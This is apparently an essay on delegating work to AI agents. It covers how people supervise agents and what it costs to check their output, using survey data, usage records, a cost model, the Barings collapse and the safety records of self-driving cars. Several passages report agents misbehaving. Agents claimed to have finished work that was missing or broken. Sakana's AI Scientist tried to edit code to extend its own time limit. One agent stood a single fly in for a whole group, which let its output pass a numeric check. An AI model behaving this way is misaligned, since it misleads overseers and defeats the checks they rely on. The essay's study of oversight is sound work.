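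The same survey gives some reason to doubt that users who stop approving each step watch the agent instead. 57% of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But those who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without looking closely, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Only 20% of all developers kept or checked a log of what the agent had done.

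The survey relied on people's own accounts of their habits and didn't test whether those who approved less carefully also interrupted more. Anthropic concludes that experienced users keep up some form of active monitoring. That may be true of many of them, but the conclusion needs better evidence than two rising averages.

### Bigger tasks and more agents

OpenAI's records show that users of Codex, its agent for programming and other office work, have been delegating larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For tasks of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

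The tasks users sent almost certainly grew larger. Sending more requests also makes a user more likely to send at least one eight-hour task, but if the mix of requests had stayed the same, a typical user would have had to send about fourteen times as many to produce the rise in eight-hour tasks. Codex users were also a small minority, fewer than 1% of the individuals who used either ChatGPT or Codex in a recent four-week period.

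OpenAI's own staff work very differently from its customers:

| In one week of June 2026 | Individual users | Users in organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Used stored instructions or tools ("skills") | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

OpenAI's staff have no limits on use, get training, and learn techniques from colleagues, so the amount people delegate depends on their workplace as well as the model. The median employee's agents ran for two and a half hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile, an employee's agents ran for a combined total of about 71 hours a day, equivalent to roughly three agents running around the clock. Nobody can follow that much work while it happens, so these employees must be judging results or accepting some of them unchecked, and Johnston and colleagues' data can't show which.

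### Who decides what, and who decides how

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines which decisions people give up, which running times and approval settings don't show. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

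These users made most of the decisions about goals and Claude made about 30%, whereas a pilot using an autopilot makes all of them. The more Claude decided, the longer it worked between instructions. It took about 8 actions per prompt when users kept control of execution, and about 16 when Claude did most of the planning too.

Claude also rated how well each user seemed to know the task. Task knowledge is different from general ability or job title, since an accountant who has never programmed can be an expert on the rules a reconciliation script must follow.

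| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per prompt | 5 | 12 |
| Words of output per prompt | 600 | 3,200 |
| Success with hard evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28% to 33% (intermediate and above) |
| The same, in sessions that ran into trouble | 4% | 15% |
| Gave up with no code written, after running into trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% (everyone but novices) |

Much of the gap in output between novices and experts comes from experts bringing different work. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of task, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that is about 41% more actions and 63% more output, compared with 140% and over 400% without those controls.

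The link between expertise and success is also less certain because Claude judged both from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a smooth session may make its user look more expert. Still, people who know the subject plausibly give better instructions and notice mistakes sooner. Most of the gain in success came between novice and intermediate users, so a working knowledge may be enough. If so, a company that stops training juniors may also get less out of its agents.

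Managers did slightly better than software engineers in sessions that produced code. Anthropic suggests that the skill of directing people may carry over to directing agents. But managers may also be more likely to tell Claude when they got what they wanted, which the study counted as evidence of success.

### Is an agent more like an employee?

*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) is the study that most directly tests the comparison with autopilots. It starts from Sheridan's framework for supervising automated systems such as autopilots and industrial robots, in which the supervisor plans, teaches the machine what to do, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers work with agents and asked them to draw how they supervised.

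The developers' drawings differed from Sheridan's framework in several ways. They merged planning and teaching, because a plan in ordinary language was already an instruction. They also showed reviewing finished work as a separate stage, along with waiting, when people left the agent running and did something else. While waiting, one developer planned the next task, and another sometimes watched YouTube. A pilot who did that would be neglecting the aircraft, but a manager normally does other work while staff do theirs.

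In this respect, managing staff is a closer comparison than cars or aircraft. But a manager who leaves people to work relies on instructions, reports, a track record, incentives and separation of duties, and a user who delegates to an agent has only some of these.

An agent follows instructions well if somebody writes them down. The developers in Park and colleagues' study listed goals, limits and signs of success, and some kept files of lessons for the agent to use in later tasks. An employee needs fewer written instructions, because a year in the finance department teaches them how the company treats a disputed refund. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reason developers gave for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% chose a risky or destructive command. Spinellis (2026), in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, adds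 that an agent often won't hesitate or object when an instruction is formally correct but absurd for the organisation.

An agent can also report at any time and in any amount of detail, but 41% of the developers often saw agents claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Employees exaggerate too, but Spinellis points out that managers have learned to recognise evasion and inexperience in people and have much less practice spotting fluent reasoning from a false premise.

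A company can collect a track record more easily for an agent than for a person. It could have the agent redo five hundred old reports before trusting it with a new one, which a job applicant would not agree to do. But an agent's record can also become outdated more easily, because the supplier may change the model without notice, and the company would then be relying on results from a partly different agent.

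Most of the incentives that managers use with employees don't apply to agents. An agent has no salary, career or reputation to protect, so a manager can't influence it with a bonus or a warning. It also has no bonus to cheat for, but it can still take shortcuts. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports that when experiments run by Sakana AI's research agent, the AI Scientist, exceeded their time limit, the agent tried to change the code to extend the limit when it should have made the experiments faster.

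### Barings and the back office

Separation of duties means that the person who carries out a transaction doesn't also record and check it. An agent can't supply this separation, so the company has to arrange it. Barings, a 230-year-old British bank, didn't separate these duties for a human employee. Nick Leeson, its trader in Singapore, effectively controlled both trading and the back office, which processes and records trades. Spinellis writes that reporting lines were so vague that nobody was clearly responsible for supervising him.

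Leeson traded without authorisation for more than two years and concealed his losses. Administrators took over Barings' parent company on 26 February 1995, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* puts the loss at £827 million the next day and £927 million once all the positions were closed.

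Barings managers in London could have sent someone to check the books in any week of those two years, whereas the crew of Air France 447 had to take over within seconds. The managers' problem was that they judged the trading they had delegated to Leeson by records he controlled. The bank's need to keep funding his positions gave them other information, but according to BTW Media, Barings went on treating his apparently exceptional profits as credible. The official inquiry also found serious control failures and confusion among managers, and noted that outside auditors and regulators had missed the losses.

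As with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, there was plenty of time to act, but that time was useless until somebody noticed the problem. At Barings, waiting also made the problem grow faster. A quarter of the losses, more than £200 million, came on a single day. Work that looks safe to leave for a month can therefore become urgent without anyone knowing.

An agent that writes the quarterly report, calculates a control total and confirms that the two agree is checking its own work, as Leeson did. If it counts refunds twice in the report, it may well do the same in the control total, and the figures will match. A refund total that someone else takes directly from the accounts would expose a mistake like this one as well as deliberate concealment like Leeson's.

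Software makes this kind of separation fairly easy. At Anthropic and Cursor, automatic checks already determine whether an action is allowed, so the decision isn't left to the agent proposing it. Park and colleagues analysed online discussions in which some developers said they have one company's agent criticise another's plan. Such separation is still uncommon in the review of finished code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 21% relied on another developer to review it and 12% on another AI tool. Two agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistake.

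### One fly for the whole group

A manager with honest reports and separate checks still has to know what good work looks like. Passi and Singh show how hard this can be with agents, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team tests whether agents can do ordinary research tasks in ways scientists would accept.

In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across flies. The agent passed because its figures fell within the permitted margin. The team discovered only by reviewing its steps that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and with a less typical fly the numbers would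 have been wrong too.

Another task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The researcher's quick test was to plot the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions. But an agent that passes data between Python and MATLAB, another programming language, can shift every label by one video frame, because Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one. The test would miss this error because the code would still run and the plot would still look fine.

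Passi and Singh conclude that to oversee a system usefully, people need to know what it can and can't do, see enough of its work, have real control over it, and be able to step in before the damage is done. They argue that putting a person in the loop often provides only the last of these, as a pause button or an approval prompt, and that stepping in depends on the other three. More records don't necessarily help. In an example from another study, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to find out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. Checking how they got the answer would have meant reading 7,230 words.

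The fieldwork describes only a few cases from one laboratory, so it can't establish how often agents fail like this. The team also examined test runs afterwards and didn't supervise agents in their daily research. A person did catch the substitute fly, which is evidence that human review can work, but someone who saw only the final numbers would have approved them. The person who caught it knew how the laboratory averages flies, had a record of the agent's steps, and had time to read it.

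The obvious remedy is to write the method into the instructions, but the team argued about how much detail to include. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the form of the answer, and a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but cost more to run with the maximal one, which surprised the lead researcher. The project's supervisor also worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, leaving the agent only to assemble work the scientists had already done. The analyst has a similar problem with the quarterly report. Instructions that cover every kind of refund might prevent the double count, but writing them requires the analyst to make many of the decisions they wanted to delegate.

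## When delegating costs less than supervising or doing the work

The analyst can decide how much detail to put into the instructions by considering the time needed to write them, the time needed to check the finished report, and the harm or extra work caused by errors, found or missed. Delegating makes sense if the total burden is less than that of writing the report by hand.

### Adding up the minutes

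Suppose the instructions take s minutes to write and the finished work takes v minutes to check. The agent makes a serious error with probability e, and the check catches it with probability d. An error costs R to repair if the analyst catches it and L if the analyst misses it. On average, delegating then costs

s + v + e·d·R + e·(1 − d)·L

and it pays if the sum is below H, the cost of doing the work oneself. (The letters start afresh here, so d and H have nothing to do with signal detection.)

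In an invented example that leaves out the agent's fee, an analyst needs 120 minutes to write a report by hand, or 10 minutes to write instructions for an agent and 15 to check the result. One in ten of the agent's reports contains a serious error. The analyst catches eight out of ten of these errors and needs an hour to repair each one. A missed error takes 500 minutes to deal with, mostly spent on corrections and apologies. Averaged over all reports, repairs add 4.8 minutes and missed errors add 10. In total, delegating takes an average of 39.8 minutes per report, so the analyst should delegate.

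If the report goes to investors and a missed error means a loss (L) of 5,000 minutes, the last term grows from 10 to 100 and the sum becomes 129.8 minutes. The analyst should now write the report by hand, even though the agent is as good as before. The totals for the two options are equal when L is 4,510 minutes.

The comparison is slightly biased against the agent because it assumes that the analyst makes no mistakes. If one in a hundred of the analyst's own reports goes out with a serious error, that adds an average of 50 minutes per report in the investor case. The total rises to 170 minutes, and delegating again takes less time.

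The analyst knows least about d, since nobody can count the errors they missed. But d hardly matters when L is small. Even if the analyst caught only 13.6% of errors, as the testers did with dangerous commands, delegating would take 69 minutes with L at 500, compared with 458 minutes with L at 5,000.

### Paying for approval

The analyst could also supervise the agent and approve each step. Let a be the extra minutes this takes, and d₂ the chance of catching an error with approvals and a final check together. Approval is then cheaper than delegating if

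a < e·(d₂ − d)·(L − R).

So approval is worthwhile only if it catches serious errors that the final check would miss. The table adds two versions of approval to the example. In one, the analyst reads forty prompts carefully. In the other, the analyst clicks through them in three minutes and then reads the report less carefully because it seems familiar.

| Option | Errors caught | Cost if L = 500 | Cost if L = 5,000 |
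|---|---|---|---|
| Write by hand | – | 120 | 120 |
| Delegate and check at the end | 80% | 39.8 | 129.8 |
| Approve carefully (40 minutes) | 95% | 73.2 | 95.7 |
| Approve by reflex (3 minutes) | 75% | 45.0 | 157.5 |

Careful approval is the best option for the investor report if it takes less than about 64 minutes. For the ordinary report, it wastes half an hour. Approving by reflex is never the best option, and it is the worst one for the investor report, even though it takes almost no time.

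The table leaves out another use of approval. A final check can't stop an email that the agent has already sent, so d is zero for that action unless someone checks it beforehand. The analyst could spend half a minute approving the email before the agent sends it, and delegate everything else.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives an economic reason why people tend to move from checking each step to checking once at the end. In its example, a data scientist defines a question, finds the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do the middle three steps as a chain, and the data scientist checks only the draft. The check is a fixed cost of the chain, so the only drawback of adding a step is a lower chance that the whole chain comes out right.

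In a simplified version, each of n steps succeeds with probability q, every check takes v minutes and catches every error, and the AI redoes any work that fails. Checking each step takes nv/q minutes on average, and checking once at the end takes v/qⁿ. With three steps, 95% reliability and 15-minute checks, checking each step takes 47 minutes and checking once takes 17.5. Checking once is quicker whenever qⁿ⁻¹ is greater than 1/n, which for three steps means any reliability above 58%.

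This can lead a company to give AI a step that a person would do better, because a handover to a person would break the chain and require another check. Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in data on what people use AI for. AI does consecutive steps more often than by chance, and it is more likely to do a given step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring ones.

The model assumes that checking a draft takes the same effort however many earlier steps the AI did, which is often false. The agent in the biology laboratory used one fly to represent a whole group, yet its final figures were still within the permitted margin. Someone who checked only the last step would have missed the error. When the AI does a long chain of steps, therefore, either v has to rise or d will fall.

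### Trips and documents

Checking a finished trip can't undo a collision, so all the safety in a car or aircraft has to come from the machine itself or from someone watching during the journey. A document, however, usually has no effect until someone sends it or acts on it. That leaves time for verification, meaning a check of whether finished work is correct and is what was wanted.

This lets people use agents that are far less reliable than any acceptable car. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on real work from 44 occupations, analyse a simple procedure: an expert tries the model, reviews the result, and does the task alone if the result isn't good enough. If the result is good enough with probability w, one attempt costs v + (1 − w)H on average, which is less than H whenever

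w > v/H.

The tasks took experts seven hours on average, and graders needed a little over an hour to compare finished pieces of work. If a review also takes an hour, the model has to succeed only about one time in seven for delegating to save time. Graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in that study, at least as good as an expert's 47.6% of the time, and later models have done better. A success rate near half is therefore high enough to save time on these tasks, though it would be far too low for a car's safe arrival.

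But the procedure works only if the expert can recognise a bad result, and two experts agreed on which piece of work was better only 71% of the time. The tasks also came with full written context, so the experts would have had little left to explain to the model, whereas in an office someone has to spend time working out what the task is.

How much delegation saves then depends on v. For code with good tests, v can be close to zero because a computer runs the tests in seconds, but the tests catch only the kinds of error that somebody thought to test for. The online shop's tests would miss the doubled discount if none of them applied a discount code. Mathematics has an even stronger check. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) explains that an agent can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer can then verify it. A person still has to confirm that the formal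 statement is the one they wanted to prove, and may find the proof too long to learn anything from. Thang Luong, who leads work on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, expects this problem and calls it "proof indigestion".

At the other extreme, a check can take as long as the work. Suppose an agent summarises two hundred customer comments. The analyst can quickly confirm that the complaints it quotes are real, but can't be sure it left out nothing important without reading all two hundred. The same goes for a list of every contract with an unusual clause, because checking for missing contracts means reading all the ones not on the list.

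Reading a sample helps if errors are common. If the agent has misread 20 of the 200 comments, a random sample of 20 has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If it has misread only two, the chance is 19%. As agents improve, a sample of the same size becomes less likely to include any of the remaining errors.

### More changes than reviewers

Even quick checks become a problem when there are enough of them. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before merging). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

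The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average developer made 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. He and colleagues estimate that AI accounts for at least a 1.5-fold increase and perhaps for all of it. The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by handing review to AI as well:

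| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

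After the switch to automated review, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. If human reviewers had been catching a lot of errors that nothing else caught, that share should have risen as more bad changes got through and had to be undone. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but only weak evidence of how useful human review was. The automated reviewers may have caught the same errors, or the human reviewers may never have caught many. The whole company switched at about the same time, so there was no comparison group.

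Reversals also undercount bad changes, because developers often repair a bad change with another change instead of undoing it. At the level of AI use reached by April 2026, pull requests that fixed bugs had grown 2.6-fold per developer, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests overall. The researchers can't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones. They found it no more likely that developers would follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks, which is mildly reassuring. But it might take years to notice that a flaw has made the code harder to maintain, or that colleagues understand less of each other's code because they review less of it.

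According to the company's records, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. That is about $19 per pull request, so saving a little of a developer's time would still cover the cost.

Public software projects show a milder version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that in more than 2,000 open-source AI projects, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs. This gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so it probably comes from a few people who submit many changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that developers closed most pull requests written jointly by people and AI without explicit review.

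Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied how much of the extra code reaches users. They tracked more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub before and after they adopted AI tools, and compared them with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180% with all the tools combined. The number of projects people worked on rose by 50%, and releases (finished versions that users can install) rose by 30%.

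Demirer and colleagues left agents that work unattended out of the 30% rise in releases because those agents can't publish releases themselves. Without those agents, the rise in commits falls from 180% to about 140%, which is still almost five times the rise in releases.

Their explanation is that software goes through several stages, and people are still needed at the later ones. They fitted a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. Let θ be how strongly a stage's output responds to the output it receives, and σ how easily that output can replace human effort. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which means that code is a poor substitute for the people who have to deal with it. Even with unlimited code, and no extra human effort at the next stage, that stage's output would grow only by a factor of

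(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)) = 0.25^(−1/3) ≈ 1.59.

That ceiling would rise if AI took over more of the later work. The study suggests this is already happening, because unattended agents increased pull requests by more than they increased commits.

The study's evidence about review is indirect, because it didn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing. Overloaded reviewers would hold back releases, but so would developers waiting for customers to try a feature. A team that publishes monthly will publish twelve versions a year however much code it writes, and each version may contain more. There may also be too few users. Most of the four app marketplaces in the study gained new apps faster than before, but total use of new apps in the three months after release didn't rise in any of them.

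### Ideas that need a laboratory

Outside software, checking is often the hardest part from the start. Google DeepMind calls its research agents "conjecture machines" because they make ideas easy to produce without making it easier to find out which are true. Cells still take time to grow, and chemical reactions are no faster than before.

Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz picked two candidates and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist agent picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring and promoted regrowth. Five drugs are too few to show that the agent chooses better. If the five had been split at random, the agent's three would have included both effective drugs 30% of the time. The laboratory also had to test the agent's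 picks as well as Peltz's.

When tests are slow, the quality of ideas matters more than their number. Suppose a scientist takes four weeks to come up with an idea that has a one in five chance of being right, while an agent's ideas take no time but have a one in ten chance. If a test takes three weeks, each success takes on average 5 × (4 + 3) = 35 weeks with the scientist's ideas and 10 × 3 = 30 weeks with the agent's. If a test takes ten weeks, the averages are 70 and 100 weeks. The agent's ideas lead to success faster when a test takes less than four weeks, and the scientist's do when it takes more.

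An agent could overcome this by ranking its ideas well, so that the laboratory tests only the best. Co-Scientist ranks its suggestions, but someone with deep expertise may still have to read the reasoning before booking the laboratory because, as one of its developers says, a single invented claim on page 10 can invalidate the whole thing.

### Workers, solvers and agents

If experts' time is scarce, it matters how companies allocate it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025) models this allocation. Everyone in the model has a knowledge level z between 0 and 1, the share of problems they can solve. Each job comes with one problem of unpredictable difficulty. A worker who can't solve it may ask a more knowledgeable colleague, called a solver. Each question takes the solver a fraction h of the time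 a job takes, whether or not the solver knows the answer.

Workers with knowledge z get stuck on a share 1 − z of their jobs, so one solver can help n workers, where

h·n·(1 − z) = 1.

Suppose answering a question takes a quarter as long as doing a job (h = 0.25). A solver can then help 20 workers who each solve 80% of their problems, but only 8 who solve half. If the solver can handle 95% of problems, the team of 20 completes 19 jobs instead of the 16 the workers would complete alone. The best solvers gain most from working with the best workers, who ask the fewest questions, so companies pair them.

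In the model, AI is a large supply of agents that all have the same knowledge. The results depend on whether these agents can work alone. If they can, they can be workers as well as solvers, and a company can replace the 20 people in the example with 20 agents. With the expert's help, the agents complete three more jobs than they would alone, while an expert working without a team completes 0.95 of a job. Competition between companies passes that gain on to the expert.

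People with little knowledge may lose from this when the agents are only about as good as ordinary workers, because the best problem solvers move to teams of agents and the remaining human workers have to ask less knowledgeable colleagues for help. When the agents are good enough, the least knowledgeable people also gain, because they can ask an agent for help. People whose knowledge exactly matches the agents' always lose.

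If AI can only give advice, it may compete with experts for advisory work but not with workers for routine jobs, and the least knowledgeable gain the most. With an AI adviser that can solve 80% of problems, someone who can solve only 20% alone completes 0.8 of a job on average instead of 0.2. Advice is free because there are more agents than people can consult and the rest go unused, so the person keeps the full 0.8. If the agents could also work alone, companies would have to pay to keep them available for questions. The person would use a fifth of an agent's time, which would cost the equivalent of 0.16 of a job and leave 0.64.

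Total output is nevertheless higher when agents can work alone, because none of them stand idle. A rule that allowed AI only to assist would therefore reduce inequality but also lower output. The model may also explain why studies disagree about who benefits from AI. Ide and Talamàs point out that the studies in which the least skilled gained most were about AI assistants. In Anthropic's later records of Claude Code users, who delegate much more, experts got more out of each prompt, which fits this explanation.

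But the model leaves out the main difficulty of delegating. Its workers always know when they are stuck, and a job that goes wrong produces nothing, so nobody has to check finished work and there are no hidden errors to cause harm (v and L in the cost formula are both zero). If the agents' errors instead looked just like their good work, the expert would have to check every job. If each check took a quarter of a job's time, the expert could supervise only 4 agents instead of 20, and would raise their total output from 3.2 jobs to 3.8. That gain of 0.6 of a job is less than the 0.95 the expert could do alone.

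Supervising agents would be worth the expert's time only if checking a job took less than about 16% of the time needed to do it. The quarterly report is just under that limit, at 12.5%, because it takes 15 minutes to check and 120 minutes to write. A summary that takes as long to check as to write is far over it.

### What the instructions leave out

An expert could spend less time checking if the instructions prevented more of the errors, but no instructions cover every case. Economists call this the problem of incomplete contracts. Companies that sign a contract can't foresee everything that might happen, and wouldn't find it worthwhile to write it all down if they could. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that the people who instruct AI agents and the developers who train them have the same problem, because nobody can fully specify what an agent should aim for.

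A request for a quarterly report leaves hundreds of details unspecified. Writing a rule to cover one of them makes sense if the rule saves more time than it takes to write. Suppose a refund in dispute between two quarters turns up in one report in fifty, the agent handles it wrongly half the time, and each mistake wastes 300 minutes. A rule about such refunds would save an average of 3 minutes per report. If it takes 2 minutes to write, the analyst should write it, even for a single report.

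If another case turns up once in 5,000 reports, a similar rule saves 0.03 minutes per report. The analyst would have to reuse it in about 67 reports to recover the 2 minutes. At four reports a year, that would take almost 17 years, so it is sensible to leave the rule out. But if there are a hundred such cases, about one report in fifty will contain at least one of them, and the instructions will regularly fall short even though the analyst made every decision correctly.

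Companies fill many of the gaps in their contracts through custom, courts or renegotiation, and employees fill gaps in their instructions from experience. Gaps also make checking harder, because the analyst will probably check the report against the instructions. A requirement that nobody wrote down may then be missing from the check too, which lowers d for the errors that the gap makes more likely.

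Agents don't always follow instructions, even when they are complete. Patwardhan and colleagues' test used unusually full task descriptions, yet failure to follow instructions was the most common reason that three of the four models they analysed lost to the human experts. The fourth, GPT-5, lost mainly because of its formatting.

Hadfield and Koh ask how agents should fill the gaps, and when they should leave a decision to a person. The cost formula suggests an answer to the second question. If answering a question takes the analyst 5 minutes and a wrong guess counts as a loss of 300 minutes, the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than a 1 in 60 chance of being wrong. In the investor report, where a wrong guess counts as a loss of 5,000 minutes, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. To apply that threshold, the agent would need to estimate its chance of error very accurately, which Google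 DeepMind describes as an unsolved problem for open-ended scientific reasoning.

The analyst can avoid some of this by telling the agent what to do in cases the instructions don't cover. For example, "Leave disputed refunds out of the totals and list them on the last page" applies even to disputes the analyst didn't foresee. The agent doesn't have to guess or wait for an answer, and the analyst can settle the whole list in a few minutes before the report goes out.

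## Keeping or removing the human backup, and who pays for failures

An analyst who finds the disputed refunds listed on the last page only has to decide what to do about them. A machine's human backup has the harder job of noticing its failures and taking over. Some people think nobody should build tools that depend on such a backup. They want machines to assist experts until the machines can do the whole job alone. Others think machines get that good only by working under supervision first.

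### Halfway across a canyon

In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the MIT economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika argue that imperfect automation is not a first step towards perfect automation, just as jumping halfway across a canyon is not a first step towards reaching the other side. They distinguish tools that replace their users' expertise and work without oversight, such as automatic gearboxes and dishwashers, from tools that add to that expertise and are of little use without it, such as chainsaws and stethoscopes. They argue that a machine built to do a whole job does neither well if it falls short, because it gets in the way of the expert who has to make up for its failures.

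Their main contrast is between an autopilot and a head-up display. An autopilot flies the aircraft until it can't, then returns control to a crew who have been watching, as on Air France 447. A head-up display is a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight that combines direction, pitch, power and airspeed into one symbol showing where the aircraft is going. Without it, the pilot has to work this out from several instruments. The pilot flies the aircraft while using the display, and so stays in practice. If the display freezes during a landing, the pilot loses some help but is already flying, so there is no handover.

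Autor and Manyika add that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with a head-up display than when the aircraft lands itself. They give no numbers, and crews often save automatic landings for the worst visibility, so the comparison may make automatic landing look worse than it is.

Their other example, from radiology, supports their case less well. In an MIT study, an AI tool read chest scans better than two-thirds of radiologists, but radiologists who could see its predictions did no better on average. (Autor and Manyika say the doctors became less accurate, but the sentence they quote from the study supports only the weaker claim that average performance didn't improve.) Doctors often overruled the tool when its predictions were confident and deferred to it when they were uncertain. Autor and Manyika blame the tool's design, since its makers built it to read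 scans as a radiologist would, not to discuss them with one. But the doctors still made every decision, which is what people usually mean by a tool that assists, so leaving the expert in charge is evidently not enough to make a tool helpful.

Autor and Manyika don't object to full automation where it works. They also accept that fading skill does no harm if the machine's failures don't need fixing right away. Their rule covers jobs that machines can't yet fully do and where a person has to prevent a disaster when the machine fails.

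Autor goes further in a 2026 paper with Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist. They argue that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless to be useful, whereas a tool that assists an expert doesn't. Their claim is right for a gearbox but too strong for writing a quarterly report, where an agent that often fails can still save time if its work is quick to check.

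### Learning on the job

The opposing view is that machines improve through use. When a supervising driver grabs the wheel, the carmaker can record a situation that its software handled badly, and customers drive on far more roads than a test fleet could. Customers and regulators also have time to get used to the technology.

Tesla has bet on this more heavily than any other carmaker. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, changes lanes and handles junctions on most roads, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch throughout. Electrek reports that Elon Musk said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would take about 10 billion miles of data, after earlier suggesting 6 billion. The fleet had driven 8.2 billion miles by February, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), and by late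 April it was adding about 29 million a day. It must therefore have passed 10 billion by the summer, but Tesla's customers still had to supervise in November.

Supervised miles are poor evidence that the software can do without the driver, though they may teach it a lot. Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD engaged, compared with its estimate of one per 660,000 miles for American drivers in general. The FSD rate doesn't show how many collisions drivers prevented. If they prevent half of the collisions that the car would otherwise have, the car alone would have one every 2.65 million miles. If they prevent nine in ten, it would have one every 530,000 miles, which is worse than the average driver.

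People can also trust automation too early. In autumn 2012, Google let employees from outside its self-driving team use its test cars for the motorway part of their commute. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, describes the trial in *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The volunteers signed forms promising to watch the road all the time, and they knew they were on camera. They found their commutes much less tiring, but one turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone with. Another fell asleep at about 55 mph, as John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, recalled in a speech reported by Business Insider.

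Google looked for ways to keep drivers engaged, then decided to build cars that didn't need a driver. Krafcik said that the better a company makes driver assistance, the more likely people are to trust it too much. This evidence consists of anecdotes from a company explaining its own strategy, and the company published no count of the lapses. But the anecdotes fit the later month-long study in which Volvo drivers used their phones more when Pilot Assist was on.

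Waymo has also been gradual, but in where its cars operate. They have no driver and carry passengers in only a few cities, and the company adds roads and cities over time. This expands the operating domain while keeping the division of work between human and machine the same. Tesla started with a very wide domain and hopes to change the division of work later. The image of the canyon leaves out Waymo's option of removing the driver first in the places where that is easiest.

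### What the crash figures show

These are the most useful recent figures for the two companies:

| Who was driving | Distance | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars with no driver, to June 2026 | 271.3 million miles | About 3 with serious injury or death, against 58 expected from human drivers |
| Tesla owners supervising FSD, US and Canada, published February 2026 | About 4.4 billion miles | 830 major collisions |
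| Tesla owners supervising FSD, five European countries, April to August 2026 | 102 million km | 12 collisions |
| Tesla's taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, January to September 2026 | Nearly 2 million miles | 24 of any severity |

The first row is the best evidence that removing the human backup can be safe. Waymo reports a 95% reduction in serious crashes and an 82% reduction in crashes with any injury. Three serious crashes is a small count, but its 95% confidence interval reaches only about 9, still far below 58. Other researchers can check most of this, because Waymo uses crash reports it must file with the US road safety agency, NHTSA, and publishes a list of them. The analysis has also been peer reviewed. However, Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

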